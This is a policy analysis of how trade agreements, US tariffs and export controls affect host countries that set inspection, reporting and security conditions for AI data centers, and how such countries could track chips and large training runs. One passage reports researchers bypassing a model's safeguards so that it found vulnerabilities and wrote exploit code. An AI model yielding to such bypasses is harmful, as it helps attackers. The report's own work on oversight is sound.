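Under Article 12 of the US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement, neither country may require a company to use or locate computers in its territory "as a condition for conducting business in that territory" (*Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade*, 2019, "The World and Japan" Database). Japan therefore can't require an American company to serve Japanese customers only from chips in Japan. It can still require the company to register any site with 10,000 chips, because the company could do business in Japan without building such a site.

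A host can test a draft rule by asking whether a company could keep its customers without building anything in the country. All four duties in the common package pass this test because they apply only to companies that choose to build or rent there.

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) contains the same ban. In the US Commerce Department's copy of the chapter, *Digital Trade* (2023), the article containing the ban has no public-policy exception, and neither does the US–Japan text. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that includes Japan, Canada and Britain but not the United States, has one. Its chapter on *Electronic Commerce* lets a member require local computers for a legitimate public policy objective if the rule is no stricter than the objective requires and isn't disguised protectionism.

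Some of the stronger measures hosts might add come closer to breaking the rules. If Japan let hospitals use AI only from certified sites in Japan, it would be requiring local computers. If it accepted certified sites in any of the five host countries, it could argue that it wasn't requiring computers in its own territory, but an American company with all its chips in Texas would still complain of unequal treatment. Buying AI for ministries only from certified sites is safer under these chapters because all three exclude government procurement, though a separate WTO agreement on procurement would still apply.

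### Which host has promised what

KORUS, the US–Korea free trade agreement, took effect in 2012, before bans on local-server rules became common. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) binds all WTO members, including the United States, but requires them to treat foreign and local companies equally only in the sectors each member has listed. The hosts have largely listed computer services.

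| Host | No duty to place computers locally | No forced access to source code | Equal treatment | Limits on investment conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | US–Japan agreement; CPTPP | US–Japan agreement; CPTPP | US–Japan agreement, for digital products; CPTPP; GATS | CPTPP |
| Canada | USMCA; CPTPP | USMCA; CPTPP | USMCA; CPTPP; GATS | USMCA; CPTPP |
| South Korea | Not in KORUS; promised to Singapore | Not in KORUS; promised to Singapore | KORUS; GATS | KORUS |
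| Britain | CPTPP; agreement with Australia | CPTPP; agreement with Australia | CPTPP; GATS | CPTPP |
| EU | Agreements with Japan and Singapore | Agreements with Japan and Singapore | GATS and several bilateral agreements | Agreements with Canada and Japan |

Only the US–Japan agreement, USMCA, KORUS and GATS give the US government a right to complain. Britain and the EU have made their more detailed digital commitments to partners other than the United States, so an American company in Frankfurt can't rely on what the EU promised Singapore. An American company that invests in Britain through a real business in Singapore might be able to use the CPTPP, although members can deny its benefits to shell companies.

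The agreements also differ in how they can be enforced. KORUS contains fewer digital trade commitments than the other two American agreements, but it lets American investors take South Korea to arbitration directly. Under USMCA, an American company in Canada generally has to persuade the US government to bring a case. The US–Japan agreement, in force since January 2020 according to Digital Policy Alert, has no investment chapter and no dispute settlement procedure. Either country can leave it on four months' notice.

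### The package in Japan, Canada and South Korea

None of these agreements prevents the three governments from counting chips. The investment chapters of USMCA and KORUS even allow a government to ask investors for information for statistical purposes, as long as the government protects business secrets. A chip register that helps inspectors find large training runs goes beyond statistics, so a host should mainly argue that the agreements don't prohibit it.

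Security standards also carry little legal risk. Japan, Canada and the United States have promised to "endeavor" to manage cyber risks with methods based on widely agreed standards. An audit against a common checklist fits that promise, and the word "endeavor" leaves room for stricter rules.

Conditions involving encryption need more care because, under Article 21 of the US–Japan agreement, Japan can't make the supplier of a commercial product reveal its secret keys or use a particular cipher as a condition of the product's sale or use. USMCA has similar rules, according to Inside Trade's *U.S.-Japan digital trade agreement includes language mirroring USMCA provisions*. A Japanese auditor could check that an operator encrypts model weights. But if Japan later required tamper-resistant counters in AI chips and asked Nvidia for the counters' keys, it could breach Article 21.

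Incident notification is the easiest of the four duties to defend. Both agreements encourage governments to share information about cyber incidents, and a 72-hour deadline doesn't favor local companies if they must meet it too.

These promises would still bind Japan if it relied on guidance instead of law, because the US–Japan agreement covers government measures in "any other form", including administrative action. An American company would have to show that the guidance amounted to a requirement, but it could make a good argument by citing the Japanese expert who said that companies take guidance to mean "obey".

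Inspecting the chip halls doesn't by itself force anyone to hand over code or technology. The main legal risk is in South Korea, where an investor could claim that inspectors had treated it unfairly or made its site worthless. The claim would be stronger if the government had approved the data center without mentioning inspections and then kept it closed for months, and weaker if the permit had already included the duty to allow inspections when construction began.

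### Models and code

Conditions that require inspecting training runs or evaluating models carry the most legal risk. Under their trade agreements with the United States, Japan and Canada may not demand access to an American company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The US trade agreement with South Korea (KORUS) has no such rule.

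Model weights probably fall outside the ban, because they are produced by training, not written by a programmer. The ban covers algorithms only when they are expressed in source code, and a file of weights isn't source code. Weights would therefore probably remain outside the ban even if a developer could argue that a trained model is an algorithm, which both agreements define as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". No panel appears to have ruled on the question.

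Inspectors might also ask for the program that controls a training run, which is clearly source code. Both agreements let a regulator see source code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if the regulator prevents unauthorized disclosure. A request about one named training run should qualify, but a rule that makes every developer deposit its code in advance probably wouldn't, because it isn't tied to a specific case.

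Under USMCA, a company may have to make its code available "to the regulatory body". The US–Japan agreement leaves out those four words, so Japan has a better argument than Canada for showing the code to a foreign inspector or a private evaluator in a joint inspection. Canada could reduce its legal risk by letting its own regulator read the code and giving the other hosts only the findings.

The CPTPP restricts hosts much less on this point because its source-code article covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The article probably doesn't protect a developer's training software, which isn't sold to the public.

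Evaluators usually don't need a finished model's code or weights to evaluate it. They can type questions into the interface customers use, or into a version without safeguards that the developer sets up for them. Stating this explicitly in the package avoids most disputes about source code.

Equal treatment is harder to guarantee, because the package's threshold might at first cover only American companies. Under GATS, a rule that is the same for everyone can still count as discrimination if it shifts competition in favor of local companies.

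American critics already make this kind of argument about South Korea. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), a report for a Washington think tank, compares the fines that Korea's competition authority imposed from 2016 to 2025. The average fine for an American company was 21 times the Korean average, or three times excluding cases about abuse of market power. Averages alone can't show bias, because the companies may differ in size and in what they did wrong. But if inspectors examined four training runs in a year and all four were American, a critic could make the same argument with an even simpler statistic.

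The host could answer that the threshold is based on the amount of computing and that Korean developers will face the same inspection when they cross it. The host would lose that defense if it exempted a favored domestic company.

### Wording that would lower the risk

The safer rules in the table would still give inspectors most of what the common package needs.

| Aim | Riskier rule | Safer rule |
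|---|---|---|
| Oversee AI services | Companies must serve local customers from chips in the country | Companies must register any large site in the country but may also serve customers from abroad |
| Check a training run | Developers must deposit code and weights before they use a site | If the records of a named run don't match, the regulator may examine the relevant code on the developer's premises |
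| Test a model | Foreign models need a test | Every model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs the same test, whoever built it |
| Protect weights | Chip suppliers must use a named cipher | Operators may use any recognized method that meets the required level of security |
| Inspect a site | New duties apply immediately to finished sites | The duties are in the permit before construction, and older sites get time to adapt |

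Hosts could also clarify the trade agreements. PECC (2025), a network of officials, academics and business people from around the Pacific, recommended widening the CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter to cover cloud computing and AI governance. Members could use the revision to state that regulators may inspect data centers and test models. That would help Britain, Canada and Japan deal with each other's companies, but it wouldn't change what Canada and Japan have promised the United States.

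### Exceptions and who judges them

A host that breaks one of these promises may still have a defense. The US–Japan agreement and USMCA's digital chapter incorporate the general exceptions in GATS, which cover public morals, public order, human life and health, and the enforcement of other lawful rules, including safety rules. The host has to show that its measure is necessary for one of these purposes. If Canada demanded a model's code, a panel would ask whether testing the model through its interface would have worked just as well.

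The WTO's best-known case on online services was a dispute between Antigua and the United States over gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, accepted that American laws against online betting protected public morals. But the United States hadn't shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies that took bets on horse races, so its defense failed. A host that tested foreign models for public safety and let similar domestic models skip the test would have the same problem.

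The Appellate Body also treated a complete ban on a service as a quota of zero, which GATS forbids in sectors where a country has promised open access. A ban on all models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be easier to challenge on this ground than a test that a model can pass.

The WTO agreements have a separate exception for essential security, and governments disagree about who decides when it applies. A country may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as supplying armed forces or an emergency in international relations. Russia used the exception to defend its restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, and argued that no panel could review its decision. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that argument and determined for itself that there was an emergency. It then ruled for Russia after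 checking only that the restrictions could plausibly protect Russia's security.

Saudi Arabia's national security defense succeeded only in part in 2020. A WTO panel accepted that the country's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found it unrelated to the Saudi failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts. In 2022, panels rejected the American claim that its steel and aluminum tariffs responded to an emergency. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body had lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

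A host could argue that a security audit protects model weights from a hostile state. It would still have to show that the audit falls under one of the circumstances listed in GATS, and this would be difficult to show for a routine chip register in peacetime.

The American agreements give hosts more freedom. Article 4 of the US–Japan text has no such list and lets each country take measures it considers necessary for its own essential security interests. KORUS goes further, because a footnote to its security article requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a government invokes it. South Korea could therefore end an arbitration over inspections by calling them a security measure. The United States has long argued that each country is the sole judge of its own security, so it would struggle to deny an ally the same right. A Korean minister might still hesitate to call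 an American cloud company a security risk.

### The trade deals of 2025 and 2026

Recent American trade deals use broader wording. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), an explainer from an American technology industry group, compares ten agreements on reciprocal trade, including those with Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan. Each takes effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures. None of the five hosts has signed such an agreement. South Korea, Britain and the EU have frameworks that CCIA describes as a basis for later binding deals.

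Malaysia promised not to make American companies give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Weights and training methods could easily count as proprietary knowledge. The agreement lets regulators see source code and algorithms for a specific inspection, but this exception doesn't mention other proprietary knowledge. A Malaysian inspector could therefore have a weaker claim to a copy of a model's weights than a Japanese inspector. If the United States offers Britain or Japan the same clause, they should ask for the exception to cover weights and training records too.

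Malaysia and Cambodia also promised to consult the United States before signing digital trade agreements with other countries if those agreements would jeopardize essential US interests, according to *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025). A host that made a similar promise might have to discuss the common package with Washington before agreeing to it with the other hosts.

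South Korea's deal of November 2025 is less strict. It isn't legally binding, but both governments committed to ensure that American companies don't face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital services. The commitment on unnecessary barriers could matter more for hosting conditions, because an American official could call inspections unnecessary even if South Korea inspected all companies equally. Britain, Japan and South Korea also signed technology deals with the United States that include passages on pro-innovation AI policy.

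Under the new agreements, a government that thinks its partner has broken a promise should generally seek consultations first, and can then act under its own law without a ruling from a neutral judge. Most of the agreements also state that they don't restrict tariffs against unfair trade practices or for national security, so Malaysia could follow every clause and still face a new tariff.

### Tariffs instead of lawsuits

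The US government can pressure a host country without proving that the country broke an agreement. Section 301 of the Trade Act lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign practice, declare it unreasonable or discriminatory, and respond with tariffs. This can happen within months. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the Trump administration's country-specific "reciprocal" tariffs. The administration opened new Section 301 investigations in March, and by July it had announced tariffs of up to 12.5 percent over forced labor, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026).

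On November 25, 2026, USTR proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, over excess manufacturing capacity. For South Korea, the new tariff would add up to 2.5 percentage points to the existing 12.5 percent, bringing the total to the 15 percent ceiling that it and the United States agreed in 2025. USTR warned that the rate could rise to 25 percent if it found South Korea's commitments unsatisfactory, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*.

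Korea's trade surplus with the United States was $102.3 billion from January to October. An extra 10-percentage-point tariff on just half that amount of Korean goods would add about $5 billion in duties. American importers would pay the duties first and then press Korean suppliers for lower prices. By comparison, the common package might cost the operator of a 100-megawatt site $20 million a year. A Korean minister who was confident of winning a case about chip inspections could still decide that they weren't worth the risk to car exports.

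The United States may next challenge foreign digital rules. Politico reported on November 22 that USTR was preparing to investigate regulations in South Korea, the EU and Australia that it thinks disadvantage American technology companies, according to SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, a Korean summary of the report. President Trump said in July that the United States would investigate the EU over fines on such companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that he has also threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services. These disputes did not concern data center inspections, but they involve some of the companies that would have to admit inspectors.

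Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. Giardini compared government action on digital policy in the eight months before and after a US memorandum in early 2025 that called for scrutiny of foreign digital rules. New restrictions on data flows fell by about a quarter, and activity on direct taxes fell by more than half. Canada withdrew its digital services tax to keep trade talks going, and Britain reportedly delayed an AI law to align with the United States. But total recorded developments fell only about 4 percent, from 2,428 to 2,328, and Giardini doesn't claim that American pressure caused the changes.

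Governments have also resisted. Britain kept its digital services tax, and the EU reportedly delayed fines on Google, Apple and Meta but eventually imposed them. After the November announcement, South Korea disputed the American findings and said it would keep its main industrial policies, according to The Korea Times' *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (2026). South Korea has been more accommodating about digital rules. Its trade minister met Google, Apple, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud division in July and assured them that Korean digital laws didn't target any country or company, according to *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'* (박, 2026).

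If hosts adopted identical conditions on the same day, the United States would find it harder to accuse any one of them of singling out American companies, but they could still face tariffs. USTR reached its November findings on all 14 economies on the same day and published a separate report on each (USTR, 2026). It could do the same to five hosts, then offer a lower tariff rate to the first one that drops inspections.

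## Do US export licences help or block common conditions?

Besides raising tariffs, the US government can decide whether a data center gets its chips. An export licence is American permission to send goods abroad, often with conditions. Some of those conditions, such as those on who rents the chips and how the operator guards them, overlap with the common package, so hosts might be able to build on them.

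### How a licence reaches a data center abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US export licensing system. Its rules cover shipments from the United States, shipments between two foreign countries and transfers within one foreign country. They also cover many chips that never enter the United States, because BIS claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. These chips remain subject to the rules after a foreign company builds them into servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

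The company that sends or transfers the chips applies for the licence. This company may be a chip designer, a server maker or, if the chips change hands inside the host country, the operator of the data center. The host government has no formal part in the licensing process, and any reports required by BIS go to Washington.

US export licences can carry detailed conditions. A January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its customers so that unauthorized parties can't use the chips remotely. The seller may send China and Macau at most half as many of the chips as it sells for use in the United States, and a laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves.

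BIS also has a validated end-user program, which lets approved buyers receive goods without a new licence for each shipment. In return, they accept on-site reviews by American officials. But those officials have no power of their own to enter a building in Britain or Japan, so a visit requires the consent of both the operator and the host government.

### Two years of changing rules

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to the chips, and embargoed countries such as China had none. Countries in between, including India, Poland and the Emirates, faced a national cap on computing power.

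Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Norway among the favored allies, but only ten of the EU's 27 members. If the EU had adopted common hosting conditions at the time, a company would have faced the same European rules in Germany and Poland but very different American rules in each.

The Diffusion Rule also split the validated end-user program for data centers in two. A company from the United States or a close ally could get one approval to build almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group, so a company with a million chips could have installed up to 70,000 in India. Companies from the middle group could apply for approval in named locations.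 Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that one approved company could get more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its entire country.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Older controls remained, including licence requirements for exports to China, most of the Middle East and Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

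That same month, President Trump announced agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers, as Brookings notes. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each of two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, if they met its security and reporting requirements. Washington had replaced a worldwide formula with terms it negotiated case by case.

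The MIT Center for International Studies mentions further guidance in May 2026 on Chinese-owned companies outside China. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for these companies but did not tell data centers to stop using chips they already had.

### The rules in force in late 2026

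A BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, along with its control on model weights and the validated end-user program for data centers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The general validated end-user program still exists.

Allied hosts can mostly continue as before. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centers in Europe, for example, can keep buying and running American chips for ordinary customers. The deciding factor is now whether a site also serves companies from China, Russia, Iran or other restricted countries.

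A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will give such a company computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. The rule also covers customers in allied countries if they train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

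Suppliers must find out how a data center checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the operator refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. An operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs its own authorization, even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this requirement also applies to American-run sites. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

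In about 45 countries, chips need a licence whoever the user is, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. In those five countries, recipients with American headquarters need no licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month on the companies involved, the destination, and the type and number of chips. In the Emirates, BIS presumes that it will approve licences, and companies on its approved list need none.

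The legal basis for parts of the rule is uncertain. BIS used to say that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale points out that the bill has not become law. If a court ruled that BIS had exceeded its powers, some of the customer checks could disappear.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. National Law Review's summary of the November rule mentions no such requirement. Location data would show the US government whether chips had left Norway, but Norway wouldn't receive the data unless the law or an agreement required sharing.

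The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, aims to increase exports rather than control them. Companies can propose complete packages of chips, models, security and other services for foreign buyers, and the US government helps to promote and finance them. The packages must still comply with export rules.

### How much of the package is already there

The American rules are stricter than the common package for Chinese customers but barely cover other customers. BIS wants to require its approval before a Chinese customer can use the computing power of 750 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, those chips would take more than ten years to reach the package's inspection threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An American developer, by contrast, could use 40,000 chips in Norway for a frontier training run without triggering the new customer rule.

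| Part of the common package | American rules in late 2026 | What the host learns automatically | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Customer checks worldwide; monthly reports on exempt shipments to five countries, none of them a candidate host | Nothing | Low, unless the host restricts sharing of customer data |
| Security standards | No general standard for sites in allied countries; individual licences can set terms | Nothing | Moderate, if two governments demand different measures |
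| Incident notification | No general duty to report stolen weights or a model's break-in; companies can disclose their own export violations | Nothing | Low |
| Inspection and evaluation access | Officials can check where chips are and who uses them; no duty based on the size of a training run | Nothing | High, if Washington restricts foreign access to the model |

US export rules and common host-country conditions overlap most in reporting. An operator in Japan that wants new Nvidia chips must already be ready to show its supplier how it checks customers and who owns them. Japan could ask for the same information with little extra work. It would still have to ask for the operator's total number of chips and their power draw, because the supplier knows only what it sold.

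Privacy rules in host countries could conflict with US export licences. If Germany barred data center operators from giving foreign suppliers their customers' ownership details, those operators would have trouble buying chips. Germany's permit could instead allow the disclosures that US export law requires, with a copy to the German authority.

A host could easily overestimate how much security it gets from US export controls. The Diffusion Rule created two approvals that came with security conditions, but the November rule abolished both approvals. A licence for one Gulf company may contain strict terms that no British site has to follow.

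Incident reports are likely to reach the US government first, even without a legal duty to report. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate US officials of significant misuse patterns and of jailbreaks, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It made no similar promise to the countries where its models run. The package's 72-hour notice would therefore give host countries something new, even if the company had already written most of the notice for US officials.

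### The Anthropic directive

A letter from the US Commerce Department to Anthropic on June 12, 2026 made the conflict over evaluation easier to imagine. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The letter covered any export of the models, including access by any foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

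The US government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

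On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos, first to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to let designated parts of the US government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

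If a similar American letter arrived after the hosts had adopted the common package, it could block the testing that the package requires. A Japanese permit, for example, would bar any model above the threshold from running in the country until Japan's institute had tested it, but the letter would bar Japanese nationals from using the model without a licence. Without one, the developer couldn't let the institute test the model and would have to keep it out of Japan. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards before Fable's release, but a ban on all foreign nationals would cover British testers too.

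Hosts could ask Washington for an advance exemption for named public evaluators. Anthropic's offer of early testing is a precedent, and the host institutes could ask to join the same tests. But the US government would decide who gets access, and a host could lose its exemption in a dispute.

### A floor for hosts to build on

A host could treat American requirements as a minimum and add its own reporting requirements. It could require operators to send it any ownership information they give their suppliers, along with a count of all their chips. It should get this from the operators because US law generally keeps licence files confidential.

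Malaysia may be moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The US was adding Malaysia to the licence list around the same time, so the minister may have been trying to satisfy American officials more than Malaysian ones. The disclosures would still give Malaysia's government its own records.

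The US has accepted allied controls in place of its own before. In September 2024, it restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools but exempted countries that adopted similar measures, including Japan and the Netherlands. Hawkins reported in *Biden govt to hit China with quantum, chip-related export prohibition* that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could then apply to its own government for permission to ship certain machines. Host countries could propose the same exchange for data centers. If their audits met an agreed standard, BIS could use them in its own reviews and process the operator's licences faster.

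Hosts can also set conditions when American officials want to visit a site. Norway, for example, could agree to a visit only if a Norwegian inspector goes along and gets a copy of the findings. One visit would then serve both governments, and the operator would have to prepare only once.

American rules might reduce leakage slightly, because they are stricter in some of the places that compete with the hosts. A British operator that builds in Malaysia must now wait for a licence, but it doesn't need one at home for ordinary customers. The difference is small for American companies, which are exempt in Malaysia as long as their suppliers file the monthly reports.

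The main weakness of this floor is that Washington keeps changing it. If a host's permits from early 2025 had only required operators to hold the American validated end-user authorization for data centers, they would now refer to an authorization that no longer exists. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement inside the US government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed BIS's rule. Hosts should therefore copy useful American requirements into their own permits in full, so that the requirements still apply if Washington drops them.

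The minimum conditions set by US export rules also leave out the risk that interests hosts most. BIS uses these rules to keep computing power away from China and other adversaries, not to find out whether an American developer is training a dangerous model in Finland. The hosts would have to write conditions for that risk themselves.

### A lever against them

On a more pessimistic view, the same rules would let Washington punish hosts for asking for common conditions. Brookings expects that even a carefully presented middle-power effort would provoke a reaction, possibly through chip licences, cloud contracts, security ties or import restrictions. The November rule makes some of this easier. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add countries to the licence list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.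 The Vanguard USA says Washington could also use import restrictions and blacklistings against countries that tolerate evasion.

If Washington added Britain to the list on Malaysia's terms, the punishment would fall mostly on Britain's own industry. American cloud companies would probably remain exempt, but a British operator such as Nscale would need a licence unless its American tenant counted as the end user. In the Carnegie model, a three-month wait for a licence could cost a 100-megawatt site slightly more than complying with the common package's duties for twelve years.

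American companies could put stricter limits on use into their cloud contracts, and the host's ministries and businesses would have to accept them or find another supplier. This could hurt a country even if its data centers already had all the chips they needed.

The November powers are meant to stop the diversion of chips to restricted countries such as China, and inspecting training runs does not divert chips. To use the powers against a host that inspects, an American official would have to argue that foreign inspectors might leak technology or that the host was careless about its customers. Those arguments would be harder to make against a host with a good security audit, which is another reason to adopt the security condition first.

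The Anthropic directive shows that the US government can act quickly and, at first, with little explanation. It is weaker evidence that the US would punish a group of allies, because the dispute concerned one model's safeguards, no host government had provoked it, and the controls also stopped American customers from using the models. The US government lifted the controls after 18 days.

Even a mild American penalty could break up a club of hosts. In the five-host game, each host has 11 units if everyone keeps the conditions and 10 if there is no agreement. If the US penalised each host by more than 1 unit, a tenth of the value of its projects, all five would be better off without the agreement. But American support could help hold the club together. If Washington gave faster licences only to hosts that kept the conditions, and this was worth 1.6 units to each, no host would gain by granting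 a waiver.

The US government would be more likely to offer such a benefit for security and customer checks than for inspections of American training runs, so hosts that want the benefit would do better to put those inspections in a separate agreement.

Using this leverage also gives allies a reason to depend less on American technology. After the June directive, politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* links the directive to the EU's plans to reduce that dependence, and Brookings argues that it strengthened demands for "AI sovereignty" around the world. Because the US government is trying to sell complete AI packages abroad, it can't often remind customers that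 it might cut off their access.

### What the United States needs from its allies

The United States also depends on goods from several of the hosts. The US government found that American production of chips and certain chipmaking machines, such as advanced lithography tools, doesn't meet domestic demand (Federal Register, 2026). Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. According to Brookings, the United States also relies on optics, wafers and other materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and on fast memory chips from South Korea.

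Washington has some control over these goods too. Rules from December 2024 extended its authority to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains even one American chip. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, BIS presumes that all chipmaking equipment contains one, so the rules apply to virtually every machine in the world. But they only allow the US government to forbid sales to certain buyers, not to make a Dutch or Korean company sell to an American one.

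An embargo would also hurt the allies themselves. If South Korea held back memory, Nvidia would soon make fewer AI processors, including those ordered by Korean data centers. If the Netherlands held back lithography machines, chip factories could keep using their existing ones, so the main effect would come later. By contrast, an American licence delay could hold up a single British project within weeks, with very little harm to the United States.

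Allied suppliers therefore offer good protection against a general cutoff, which would hurt both sides, but little against a slow licence for one company. The Netherlands, for example, is unlikely to risk ASML's business to spare Nscale an extra three-month wait for chips.

The hosts could prepare for smaller disputes in other ways. Brookings recommends keeping shared stocks of chips, buying from several suppliers and using software that can move between data centers. Hosts could also agree in advance that if Washington delays chips for one member because of the common conditions, the others will lend it computing capacity. Existing data centers would give them some time. If chips are replaced every four years, as the Carnegie model assumes, a site that has just installed new ones could keep serving ordinary customers through most of a presidential term.

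## Could host-state reports be joined into a registry of large training runs?

If operators reported honestly and used the same identifier for the same job, host countries could combine the reports to find a training run that a developer had split across those countries. The combined reports would miss any part of the run that took place elsewhere, such as in Texas. Most of the necessary reports don't exist yet, because governments mainly collect information about data centers' electricity use and security.

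### Sites, chips and runs

Hosts could keep three records. A register of sites lists buildings, their owners and their power supply. A register of chips lists how many chips of each type an operator has and where they are. A training-run registry is a shared list of training runs above a compute threshold, with the amount of compute each one used.

Different companies hold different facts for each record. The operator can count the chips, and the chip designer knows how many it delivered. Only the developer knows for certain what the chips are computing and whether it is also training the same model elsewhere.

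*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips more than on buildings. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers can increasingly split one training run across several sites. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments can track the chips from the factory. A host could begin by comparing delivery records with the operator's count. If Nvidia delivered 12,000 chips and the operator registered 9,000, the operator would have to account for the missing 3,000.

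Electricity records provide a rough check. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. A site with a 30-megawatt grid connection can then run at most 20,000 chips, which would take about 145 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the speed assumed in earlier examples. The host can therefore rule out many small sites without asking what they compute, but it must update the calculation as chips become more efficient.

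Power use can also suggest what kind of work a site does. Elhub's *Datasenter vs krypto* (2025), an analysis of Norwegian electricity data, found that data centers often use the least power around 4 a.m. Cryptocurrency miners use a fairly steady amount but can switch their machines on or off within seconds. Elhub had guessed that a fall in consumption in December 2022 came from mining, and the sites' operators later told the regulator they were involved in it.

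A government would have more trouble identifying AI training from power data. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often inspectors using this data would mistake other work for training.

### What governments already collect

The EU requires larger data centers to submit energy reports, which go into a European database under a European Commission regulation. The reports are due by May 15 each year and cover energy and sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from EUDCA, the industry's European association. The Commission says the database covers energy performance and water use. None of the published categories is specific to AI.

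In September 2026 the Commission approved public efficiency labels for these sites, with the first due by August 15, 2027. The new indicators listed in Mondaq's *Data Centres* concern energy sources, such as nuclear and renewable power. According to the Greek technology publication InfoCom (2026), other data about individual sites will stay confidential, and sites that serve only defense and civil protection don't have to report.

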